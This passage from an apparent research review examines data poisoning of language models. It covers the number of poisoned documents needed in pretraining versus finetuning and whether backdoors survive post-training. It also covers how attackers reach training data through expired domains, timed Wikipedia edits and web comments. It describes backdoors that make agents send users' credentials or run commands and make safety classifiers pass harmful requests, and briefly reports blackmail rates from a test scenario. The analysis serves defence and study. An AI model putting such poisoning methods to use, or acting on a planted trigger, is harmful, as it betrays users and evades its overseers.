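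Commercial corpora are much larger than any in the study. Olmo 3's pretraining data is about 23 times the size of the study's largest corpus, and nobody has checked whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues found that 250 documents were too few to make an agent run a malicious command, and used about 500,000 in their main runs.

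### Rearranging the poison within a pretraining run

To save compute, Souly and colleagues tested the arrangement of poisoned examples in their resumed Pythia runs, where the target behaviour was the switch from English to German. They varied how often a batch contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and how much of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%).

In runs with overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At a given count, models trained at lower rates had seen more clean text, but this made little difference.

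The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that packing many examples into one batch wastes some of them. This is plausible, because common optimisers limit how far the weights move in one update, however strongly the examples in the batch agree. The effect should rarely matter to a real attacker, whose documents would be spread thinly through the training data. With 250 poisoned documents, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained about one per billion tokens.

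The researchers also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as it trains. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's 143,000-batch run and trained each on entirely poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after about four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, which illustrates how inefficient concentrated poison can be.

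The concentrated poison also made the backdoor less precise, so phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set it off. Further pretraining on clean data quickly corrected this, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. An attacker could therefore benefit from poisoning early, since a backdoor that fewer phrases set off is harder to find by accident.

### Finetuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

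Souly and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, mixed in different numbers of poisoned examples, and repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect. One model, finetuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger and none without it.

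The attack followed the same pattern on GPT-3.5 Turbo but needed more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its finetuning service trains a model.

They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest dataset, because cost limited them to a single run for most of the poison counts.

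The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16. Lower learning rates also increased the number needed for Llama. The count is therefore constant only for a given training recipe, which the attacker usually doesn't choose.

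The order of the training data also affected the attack. Souly and colleagues normally shuffled the poisoned examples among the clean ones, which worked best. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's finetuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack success rate to almost zero. Putting the poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them, but 20 had no effect.

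Oddly, 20 poisoned examples at the start left some of the backdoor in place after 10,000 examples in total. The clean data must have made the model harder to poison without fully removing a backdoor it had already learned. Shortening the clean finetuning beforehand also reduced the number of poisoned examples needed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the Pythia result, where earlier clean training offered no protection. Poisoned examples late in training were much less effective when they used a declining learning rate, because the last updates were small.

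### A formula fitted to the finetuning results

Souly and colleagues used software to search for simple formulas that fitted their results. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, with *n* training examples of which *b* are poisoned, it found

ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

The base 2/*n* is very small, but the exponent 0.9^*b* shrinks towards zero as the poison count *b* grows. Any positive number raised to a power close to zero is close to 1, so the ASR approaches 100%. For example, with *b* = 50 and *n* = 1,000, the exponent is about 0.005 and the ASR is 0.002^0.005, or about 97%.

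| Poisoned examples | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 20 | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| 50 | 97% | 96% | 95% |

The size of the dataset makes a visible difference at 20 poisoned examples and almost none at 50. Solving the formula for *b* gives

*b* = ln[ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/0.9)

To reach 80%, the formula requires about 32 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 37 when it is 100,000.

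This formula is only a curve fitted to the results. The 32 to 37 examples it gives are fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues report from the runs themselves, so it is a better guide to the weak influence of *n* than to the exact number of examples. With no poison, it gives an ASR of 2/*n*, which implausibly makes a clean model's rate of switching to German depend on the size of its finetuning set. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data, or to the mathematical operations the software may use, can produce a different equation. Their formula for Llama has a different form, with a ceiling of 86%, and the one for Pythia doesn't contain *n*.

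### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

One possible explanation comes from the earlier toy model, where the score for the target behaviour is a general inclination plus an extra weight for the trigger. In that model, clean examples lower only the general inclination.

Suppose that poison makes up a small share *r* of the data. Before the model has learned the trigger, the upward push from the poison and the downward push from the clean data balance when the model gives the target behaviour a probability of about *r*, which corresponds to a score of about ln *r*. The trigger's weight must then reach about ln(1/*r*) to raise the probability to one half. Each poisoned example adds roughly the learning rate *η* to that weight for as long as the model's prediction is badly wrong. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore roughly

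ln(1/*r*) / *η*

For the two shares in the pretraining experiment, 0.0035% and 0.00016%, ln(1/*r*) is 10.3 and 13.3. So in the toy model, 22 times as much data requires only about 30% more poisoned documents. An experiment that tested 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss a difference that small, and a larger model's faster learning might cancel it.

The toy model correctly implies that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. It also implies that raising the learning rate 16-fold would cut that number 16-fold, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo the number fell by a factor of 4.5. The toy model can't explain why later training on clean data erodes a backdoor, because nothing in it reduces the trigger's weight.

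*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a more rigorous analysis of a network with a single artificial neuron. The trigger strength needed for a successful attack scales as the poisoned share to the power −1/2 if the network can't learn new features from its data, and to the power −1/4 if it can. When the share falls 22-fold, the trigger must be 4.7 times as strong without feature learning, but only 2.2 times as strong with it. The paper offers this as a mechanism for the constant count, but it shows only that feature learning makes dilution much less effective, since the network still needs a somewhat stronger trigger as the share falls.

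The ratio of poisoned to clean examples can matter more than the number of poisoned ones. In the finetuning experiments of Clarke and colleagues, where clean examples help to create the backdoor, 4,743 poisoned examples mixed with 95,257 clean ones produced the target behaviour 70% of the time, while 150,000 of each produced it only 26% of the time. The poisoned examples in these experiments contained only faint traces of the target behaviour, whereas those of Souly and colleagues showed it openly, so the rule that the count matters most may apply only to explicit poison.

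### Whether larger models need less poison

If larger models learn more from each example, that would help explain why a smaller share of poisoned data is enough to poison them. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this by finetuning 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset contained 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. The experiment isolates the effect of model size, but it can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, because the dataset size was fixed.

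One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another made them biased against a politician. Larger models learned both significantly faster. The third kind, the only backdoor, made the models write code with a security flaw when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Larger models also tended to learn this faster, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13 after five passes through the data). The estimated effect was also small. A model ten times larger scored about 0.06 higher on a backdoor scale from −1 to 1, assuming Bowen and colleagues used natural logarithms.

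One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, at least for the two kinds of poison without a trigger. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend would be significant after most passes, but this is weak evidence because the family would be excluded after seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues also point out that earlier results conflicted, citing a second attack by Wan and colleagues, meant to degrade a model's answers in general, that affected the largest of three models least.

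Souly and colleagues combine these findings with their own and conclude that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly easy to poison. Their own pretraining curves support only the weaker claim that larger models were no harder to poison. Apart from clean controls, Bowen and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 0.5%. That is about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model, so their trend may not hold at rates that low.

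### The count for other behaviours

Later finetuning studies have mostly confirmed that the amount of clean data has little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed, but that number varies a great deal between studies. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Anthropic uses to screen requests for dangerous content. They assumed the attacker is an insider who edits the training data so that the classifier lets through any request containing a secret phrase.

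They finetuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, and added 8, 16 or 32 poisoned ones. At all three dataset sizes, 32 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. This closely replicates the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays about the same as the dataset grows, although the largest dataset was only four times the size of the smallest. The trigger phrase also resembled an instruction not to flag the request, which may have made it easier to learn than a meaningless string.

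Bowers and colleagues needed eight times as many poisoned examples, 256 instead of 32, to make the backdoor more precise. They worried that the poisoned classifier might also let through requests with phrases similar to the trigger, which testers could notice, so they added a correctly labelled example with an altered phrase for every poisoned one. In a smaller test on one of Anthropic's own classifiers, also with altered phrases, the classifier let through 67 of 100 harmful requests with 32 poisoned examples and all 100 with 128. They ran each of those settings only once.

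Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed even more poisoned examples in *SilentCall*. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a certain year. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, and it showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the data increased.

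Near the threshold, the ASR depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with the same data but different seeds ended with almost the same training loss, yet their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A threshold estimated from a single run at each poison count could therefore be far off.

In these experiments, the agent learned from clean data when not to perform the malicious action, though clean data didn't stop it from learning the action. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

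*TARE* (2026), a study of defences, reports that the success of a backdoor in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model levelled off at 250 poisoned documents. This matches the pretraining result, but the test varied only the amount of poison, so it can't show whether success depended on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

The table compares the experiments that varied the amount of clean data. The third row shows the attack by Tan and colleagues in which the poisoned answers contained only the word "Sure".

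| Target behaviour | Stage | Amount of data | Range | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens | 43-fold | 250 (100 failed) |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Finetuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 100-fold | 50 to 90 |
| Agree to harmful requests | Finetuning | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | 10-fold | About 50 |
| Let harmful requests through a classifier | Finetuning | 8,000 to 33,000 examples | 4-fold | 32, or 256 for a more precise backdoor |
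| Send credentials to an attacker | Finetuning | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 4-fold | About 1,000 (fewer than 750 failed) |

The experiments in this table differ in target behaviour, model, learning rate, length of the poisoned examples and how they measure success, so the ratio of 250 to 50 doesn't show that pretraining takes five times as many poisoned examples as finetuning. The counts in the finetuning rows alone differ by a factor of about 30.

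The language-switching backdoor, which Souly and colleagues tested at both stages, comes closest to a fair comparison. In pretraining, Pythia needed about 4,096 poisoned examples in four fully poisoned batches. In finetuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90, with one per batch. Pythia therefore needed at least 45 times as many poisoned examples but less than a tenth as many updates containing poison, so the comparison depends heavily on whether one counts examples or updates. A proper comparison would require inserting the same backdoor into the same model at both stages, with matched learning rates and batches.

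### What happened after simulated alignment training

These counts show how many poisoned examples it takes to create a backdoor, but a backdoor that needs only 250 documents may not survive post-training. Souly and colleagues tested this on a small scale, using the language switch. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, so their simulated alignment data paired German questions with English answers.

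They applied this training to two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that they had finetuned with 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. About 100 alignment examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. In the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 alignment examples reduced the rate to nearly zero, whether or not the researchers first taught the model to follow instructions.

This training may have been unusually effective because it directly opposed the target behaviour. Ordinary post-training might not discourage gibberish after a rare phrase, for example. Souly and colleagues did not post-train any of their 72 pretrained models, and they used neither DPO nor RL on the others. They say they have not assessed whether backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

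The only alignment training in the study by Souly and colleagues removed most or nearly all of the backdoor, but later papers sometimes cite the study as if the backdoor had survived. Hu and colleagues, for example, cite it along with Zhang and colleagues as evidence that the effects of pretraining poison survive SFT and DPO. Zhang and colleagues did show this for some of their attacks.

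## Whether finetuning experiments can stand in for pretraining poisoning

Finetuning is so much cheaper than pretraining that researchers would like to use it as a substitute. They could put a backdoor into a finished model, see what removes or reveals it, and apply the answer to models that learned their backdoors from web pages. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. Finetuning can give a model a certain backdoor.
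2. Poisoned pretraining data would give it a similar one.
3. So whatever removes or detects the finetuned backdoor would also work on the pretrained one.

Finetuning experiments leave little doubt about the first step, at least for behaviours within the starting model's abilities. The second is harder to assess, because two backdoors can have the same attack success rate (ASR) but respond differently to clean training. The two film-review backdoors of Cui and colleagues, for example, were equally reliable at first, but only one remained intact after clean finetuning. If backdoors from the same stage can differ this much, a matching ASR can't show that a finetuned backdoor is a good stand-in for a pretrained one.

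### What the two stages have in common

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data in both pretraining and finetuning, which is the best evidence that the two stages are similar. Their Pythia runs started from saved checkpoints, as finetuning does, and showed the same pattern as full pretraining runs. Early and late checkpoints learned the backdoor about equally fast, even when each kept its original learning rate, although the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results in that case.

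These results concern how a model acquires a backdoor. Even if a backdoor is equally easy to acquire at two stages, it could be harder to remove at one of them. Because the Pythia runs kept the data, objective, batch size and optimiser state of the original pretraining, they are good evidence that resuming a run can replace repeating it, but weaker evidence about finetuning on a few thousand chat examples. Even the comparison with full runs is indirect, because the backdoor made models switch to German in the resumed runs and produce gibberish in the full runs.

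### What finetuning leaves out

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training from scratch has different dynamics from finetuning, but they propose no mechanism. One possible mechanism is the amount of clean training that follows the poison. In pretraining, only a small part of the run usually follows the last poisoned document, because the attacker's documents arrive at random points throughout. If *n* documents fall at random in a corpus of *T* tokens, the last one arrives on average *T*/(*n* + 1) tokens before the end. With 250 documents, that is about 1 billion tokens in a corpus of 260 billion and 24 billion in Olmo 3's corpus.

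Olmo 3 then went through another 150 billion tokens of midtraining and long-document training before post-training began. In one Pythia run, Souly and colleagues followed a backdoor through about 1,000 clean steps, or 2 billion tokens, and its ASR fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the amount of clean training doubled. Going from 2 billion tokens to 174 billion takes more than six further doublings, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold that long.

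The format of the poison also differs. In a finetuning experiment, the trigger usually appears in the same chat format during training and testing, while someone who poisons web pages has to guess the format. Hu and colleagues spread their demonstrations over 32 chat templates, none of which the finished agent used.

Many finetuning experiments also train only an adapter, such as LoRA, instead of the whole model. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's finetuning service probably works this way, and that their GPT-3.5 backdoor was therefore stored in relatively few weights. This might help explain why about 100 examples of simulated alignment training removed most of it. But such training also removed the backdoor they inserted into Pythia by ordinary pretraining, so the adapter can't be the whole explanation. Learning rates also make the comparison harder, since higher rates reduce the number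 of poisoned examples needed to insert a backdoor.

The order of the data differs too. In most persistence experiments, researchers insert the whole backdoor in one block and then train only on clean data, whereas poison in a web corpus is spread throughout training. This matters because training on clean data after the poison nearly erased Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor, but mixing the two did not.

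Detection results may transfer worst, because late finetuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned Llama models on 100 easy science questions. It answered 75% correctly, down from 95% before finetuning, and it refused 39% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, up from 6%. Finetuning without poison cut the science score to 50%, although some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. The poisoned Pythia model stayed within one percentage point of the clean model on every benchmark. A detector that responds to general damage from finetuning could therefore do well on the Llama model and miss the Pythia one.

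### Why some backdoors survive later training

Three well-known results seem to conflict. The backdoors that *Sleeper Agents* inserted by finetuning survived safety training. A backdoor inserted during pretraining to suppress refusals had no measurable effect after safety training, but another inserted into an agent during pretraining survived all of post-training.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stage of insertion look less important. The researchers finetuned a backdoor against refusals into four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate of over 90%. Clean training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, then brought the rate close to zero in every model. Clean DPO had the same effect, in the smallest model even with 4% of the refusal examples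 poisoned.

The table compares the main experiments that measured a poisoned behaviour after further training. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Study | Target behaviour | Stage of insertion | Form of the poison | Later training | Size | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Insecure code | Finetuning | Example answers | RL for safety | Claude-family model | Flaws in code when triggered | Survived |
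| Sanderson and colleagues | Answer harmful requests | SFT | Example answers | DPO or PPO | 1.7–8 | Harmful answers, checked by hand | Near zero |
| Zhan and colleagues | Send credentials | Finetuning | Agent traces | SFT, RL | 3–30 | One attempt per prompt | 7–20% |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Resumed pretraining | Text that turns into German | SFT that opposed the behaviour | 6.9 | Outputs that switch language | Near zero |
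| Zhang and colleagues | Answer harmful requests | Pretraining | Chat transcripts | SFT, DPO | 0.6–7 | Unsafe answers, against a clean model | No consistent rise |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | Chat transcripts | SFT, DPO | 0.6–7 | Share of gibberish answers | Up to 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | Run a command, file-path trigger | Pretraining | Statements of the rule | SFT, DPO, RL | 0.6–4 | Any of 32 attempts | 13–93% |
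| Hu and colleagues | Run a command, file-path trigger | Pretraining | Chat transcripts | SFT, DPO, RL | 0.6–4 | Any of 32 attempts | 0–3% |
| Graf and colleagues | Prefer a brand, no trigger | Pretraining | Chat transcripts | SFT | 0.065–1.3 | Which of two answers is more probable | 4–40% of the effect left |

One backdoor against refusals was inserted during pretraining and the other during finetuning, but neither had a clear effect after later training on HH-RLHF, a public dataset that includes harmful requests and judgements about which answer is safer. This data teaches nearly the opposite of the target behaviour. The finetuned backdoor had certainly formed before the later training, so clean training can remove such a backdoor, but the pretrained one may never have formed properly.

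A backdoor may last unless later training contradicts it. The backdoor that produced gibberish after a rare string survived training on ordinary chat data, which doesn't specifically discourage that behaviour. The switch to German disappeared under training designed to oppose it. A reward for helpful and harmless conversation may seldom penalise a security flaw that appears only with a trigger, which would explain why the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* persisted.

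This explanation fits the agent results less well. Zhan et al. and Hu et al. both put their agents through supervised finetuning on clean data full of correct commands. The finetuned backdoor lost most of its strength, while the pretrained one grew stronger. But the finetuned backdoor came from demonstrations, which also did badly in pretraining. Only stated rules worked well there. The form of the poison may therefore matter more than the training stage. However, the pretrained demonstrations may have failed because the model never learned them, and neither team finetuned a model on stated rules for comparison.

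Part of the gap between the agents comes from how the studies measured success. After clean training, Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model sent the credentials in 20% of tests when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. Hu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked, which gives higher rates than a single attempt.

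A low ASR also doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the preference data for PPO had almost no effect by itself, but it worked in their larger models when the SFT data had contained poison with the same trigger. Some trace of the earlier backdoor must therefore have remained. A round of clean DPO between the two stages largely prevented this effect. Pretrained backdoors might leave similar traces, but the published tests would not have revealed them.

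### Why studies disagree about model size

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much more likely to run the attacker's command, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after SFT. Finetuning experiments don't settle how model size affects backdoors, since Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor survived best in the middle of their three model sizes.

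In both pretraining studies, other factors changed along with model size. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, which came to 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 25 for the largest, so a trend across sizes might partly reflect how thoroughly each model was trained. Graf and colleagues increased the amounts of both poison and clean text as the models grew.

There is some reason to take this seriously. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the damage that poison does to a model's predictions of clean text roughly follows *Cε^a*, where *ε* is the poisoning rate. Both *C* and *a* changed during training, and both were higher in larger models at a comparable point in training. For two models of different sizes, the ratio of the damage is then

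(*C*₂/*C*₁) · *ε*^(*a*₂ − *a*₁)

If the second model is larger, *C*₂/*C*₁ is above 1, but the other factor shrinks towards zero as *ε* falls. The larger model could therefore be more sensitive at high poisoning rates and less sensitive at very low ones. This is only an analogy, since the formula describes general damage and not a backdoor, but it shows that larger models could be more vulnerable to backdoors at some poisoning rates and not at others.

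The tasks differ as well. To run the command, an agent must notice the trigger, recall the rule and write a working command in a chat, and a larger model may be better at all of this. Comparing the probabilities of two ready-made answers requires much less skill. This would explain why command execution rose with size, but not why the brand preference faded faster in larger models. Larger models might learn more from the clean SFT examples, just as they seem to learn more from poison. This is a conjecture, and one reason to doubt it is that ordinary chat and safety data contain little that would contradict a preference for one brand.

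### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning is a compromise between pretraining and finetuning experiments. Researchers describe a claim they want a model to believe, have a language model write many documents that treat it as true, and train the first model on these documents by next-token prediction. The documents might be news articles, company memos or evaluation reports. The training text and objective resemble those of pretraining, but the method needs only as much compute as finetuning. Hu and colleagues modelled their rule-stating poison on this method.

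The content of the documents seems to matter more than their apparent source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) rewrote its documents in several ways and tested how firmly models believed the claims in them. Belief depended mostly on whether the documents were consistent with one another and repeated the claim clearly. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing all signs of credibility, made little difference. If this also holds in pretraining, poisoned pages would have to agree with one another but wouldn't have to look authoritative.

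Researchers usually apply the method to a finished assistant, which raises the same question about timing as a finetuned backdoor. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering it in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on documents about an AI that cares strongly about animal welfare. One version got the documents in midtraining, before post-training on 200,000 examples, and the other got them after post-training.

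Both versions gave the people and organisations invented in the documents a 94–95% probability of being real, but the behaviour was stronger after late training. On a 100-point scale, the late version scored 66 and the midtrained version 46, compared with 29 for a control model trained without such documents.

Late training also had worse side effects. The late version became more likely to accept as real made-up things that the documents never mentioned, by roughly 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for the midtrained version. Its score on school mathematics problems fell to 3%, while the midtrained version scored 92%. The midtraining mix also contained ordinary web text, so the two versions differed in more than timing. Still, the experiment suggests that late insertion can exaggerate a behaviour and damage the model in ways that insertion before post-training doesn't.

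Nutter and colleagues propose a cheaper approximation called grafting. They train a copy of the base model on the documents, calculate how its weights changed, and add the change to the finished assistant:

grafted weights = assistant's weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before)

Grafting caused less collateral damage than training the assistant directly, and a change calculated once worked on several later checkpoints. But the grafted change never goes through post-training, so grafting can't show whether post-training would have removed it.

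Grafting also gave some independent evidence that stated claims carry over better than demonstrated responses. Finetuning an assistant on conversations containing bad medical or financial advice made it give misaligned answers to 15% and 17% of unrelated questions, respectively. When Nutter and colleagues instead finetuned the base model on these conversations and grafted the resulting change onto the assistant, the rate was at most 0.13%. It reached 12% to 16% only when they multiplied the change by 2.5 to 3. The documents had worked without this scaling, although grafting sometimes weakened the behaviour they taught.

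### Midtraining as an untested case

No experiment discussed here has put a triggered backdoor into midtraining data or tested whether one inserted earlier survives that stage. Midtraining might weaken the poison by adding many billions of clean tokens. It might also bring out a hidden backdoor, because midtraining mixes often contain instructions and question-and-answer pairs, and SFT on such material greatly strengthened the command backdoor.

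Poison could also enter during midtraining. For Olmo 3, 250 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used would make up about 0.0004% of the midtraining tokens, or 59 times their share of pretraining. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, this larger share would not help the attacker much. However, the poison would only have to survive about 50 billion more tokens of base training, although a low learning rate late in training could cancel this advantage.

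The closest evidence concerns good behaviour rather than backdoors. Nutter and colleagues tested a 120-billion-parameter model that another team had midtrained on documents describing desirable values. Before SFT, this model never resorted to blackmail in a standard test scenario, while a control model did so 19% of the time. After SFT, the rates were 31.5% and 37%, and after RL they were 32.5% and 45%. Post-training therefore removed much of the benefit, but not all of it. Grafting the same change onto the finished control model gave rates of about 1% or less, which shows how much a shortcut can overstate a change's ability to survive post-training. However, the documents about values made up half of the midtraining text, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of a few hundred poisoned pages.

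### An experiment that would isolate the stage

To test whether finetuning can substitute for pretraining poisoning, researchers would have to insert the same backdoor into the same model at different stages of training and then apply identical post-training. No published study appears to have done this for a triggered backdoor. Nutter and colleagues come closest, but their documents taught beliefs and values rather than a triggered backdoor.

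One set of models would be trained on the poisoned documents throughout pretraining, another during midtraining, and a third in a short finetuning run on the completed base model. All would then go through the same SFT, DPO and RL. A clean control should receive the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, so that any damage from that training isn't mistaken for an effect of the poison.

Besides matching the number of poisoned documents, researchers should run a second comparison in which they adjust that number until all the backdoors are equally strong before post-training, because Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor's initial strength affects how much of it survives. They should measure strength in both the poison's format and the final chat format, since base models may not show what they have learned when the format is unfamiliar. They should also repeat the comparison with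 poison that states a rule and poison that demonstrates it, and with one behaviour that the clean data contradicts and one that it doesn't.

The experiment would need a manageable amount of computation. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. Three poisoned runs and three clean ones would need less computation in total than the largest run by Souly and colleagues, and the later insertions could all start from the clean models. Hu and colleagues already have most of what the experiment requires: the poisoned documents, the pretrained backdoors, a clean base model of each size and a full post-training pipeline. They could make a first comparison by finetuning the clean 4-billion-parameter base model on their rule-stating documents and putting it through that pipeline. If the resulting agent ran the command about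 as often as the one poisoned in pretraining, finetuning would be a reasonable substitute for pretraining poisoning in studies of this backdoor's persistence.

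## Measurements of attackers' access to each stage

The experiments described so far all assume that the attacker has already poisoned the training data or taken control of the model. The dispute over which stage is the more realistic target depends on how hard it is to gain that access. Researchers have measured how much of a pretraining corpus an outsider could alter, but for finetuning they have mostly shown what an attacker could do after gaining access.

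### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made the first measurement of attackers' access in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They pointed out that researchers had assumed in hundreds of earlier papers that an attacker could modify the training data, and they looked for ways to do it.

Attackers can tamper with training data when a dataset consists of links. Curators of large image collections often publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who uses the collection has to download the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on domain names and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection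 of about 400 million.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether people still download these old lists. They bought six expired domains from each collection they monitored, logged every request for an image, and answered it with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This is solid evidence about image collections, but it applies poorly to text. Common Crawl and Wikipedia distribute copies of the text itself, so an attacker has no later download to intercept.

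Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on official snapshots rather than the live site. English Wikipedia makes a snapshot twice a month, and at the time of the study the process copied articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made shortly before an article was copied would stay in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removed it from the live page.

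An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early may not last until the copy. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated the share of articles that an attacker could alter as the average, over all articles, of

P(the edit comes before the copy) × P(nobody reverts it before the copy)

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making malicious edits just before a snapshot is taken. The estimate rests on cautious assumptions about how well an attacker could predict the timing, and on 18 months of edit records, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The same method gave higher figures for 22 of the 35 other language editions tested, up to 25.3%.

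Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and the 6.5% doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast anyone can edit or its bans on abusive users, which they think would probably prevent poisoning on that scale. The figure is better read as the share of articles where a single well-timed edit would get through than as the share one attacker could alter in a single night.

Zhang and colleagues used the estimate to argue that their poisoning rate of 0.1% was practical. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for the original OLMo, so altering 6.5% of it would poison

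0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028

or a little under 0.3% of the corpus (they give 0.27%). This depends heavily on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, the data behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, according to Graf and colleagues. By that measure, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.004% of the corpus. But English Wikipedia has several million articles, so this would still be hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents, far more than the 250 that were enough for a gibberish backdoor.

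Six of the image collections have since started publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does, and Carlini and colleagues added a check for these hashes to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hash, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

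For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release long enough for trusted editors to undo vandalism. The Wikimedia researchers they contacted acknowledged the weakness, though the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia changed its procedure. Neither remedy would help much with Common Crawl, because the open web has no trusted original version and no editors reviewing all of it.

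### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues studied a route into that much larger part of the corpus. Many websites let strangers add text through comment sections, and a crawler copies the comments along with the page. The researchers estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data:

P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment survives extraction) × P(the page passes the filters)

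= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with short questions and answers favouring one brand, and ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3. The table follows 100,000 pages through the process.

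| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The extraction tool keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the checks for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 134 |

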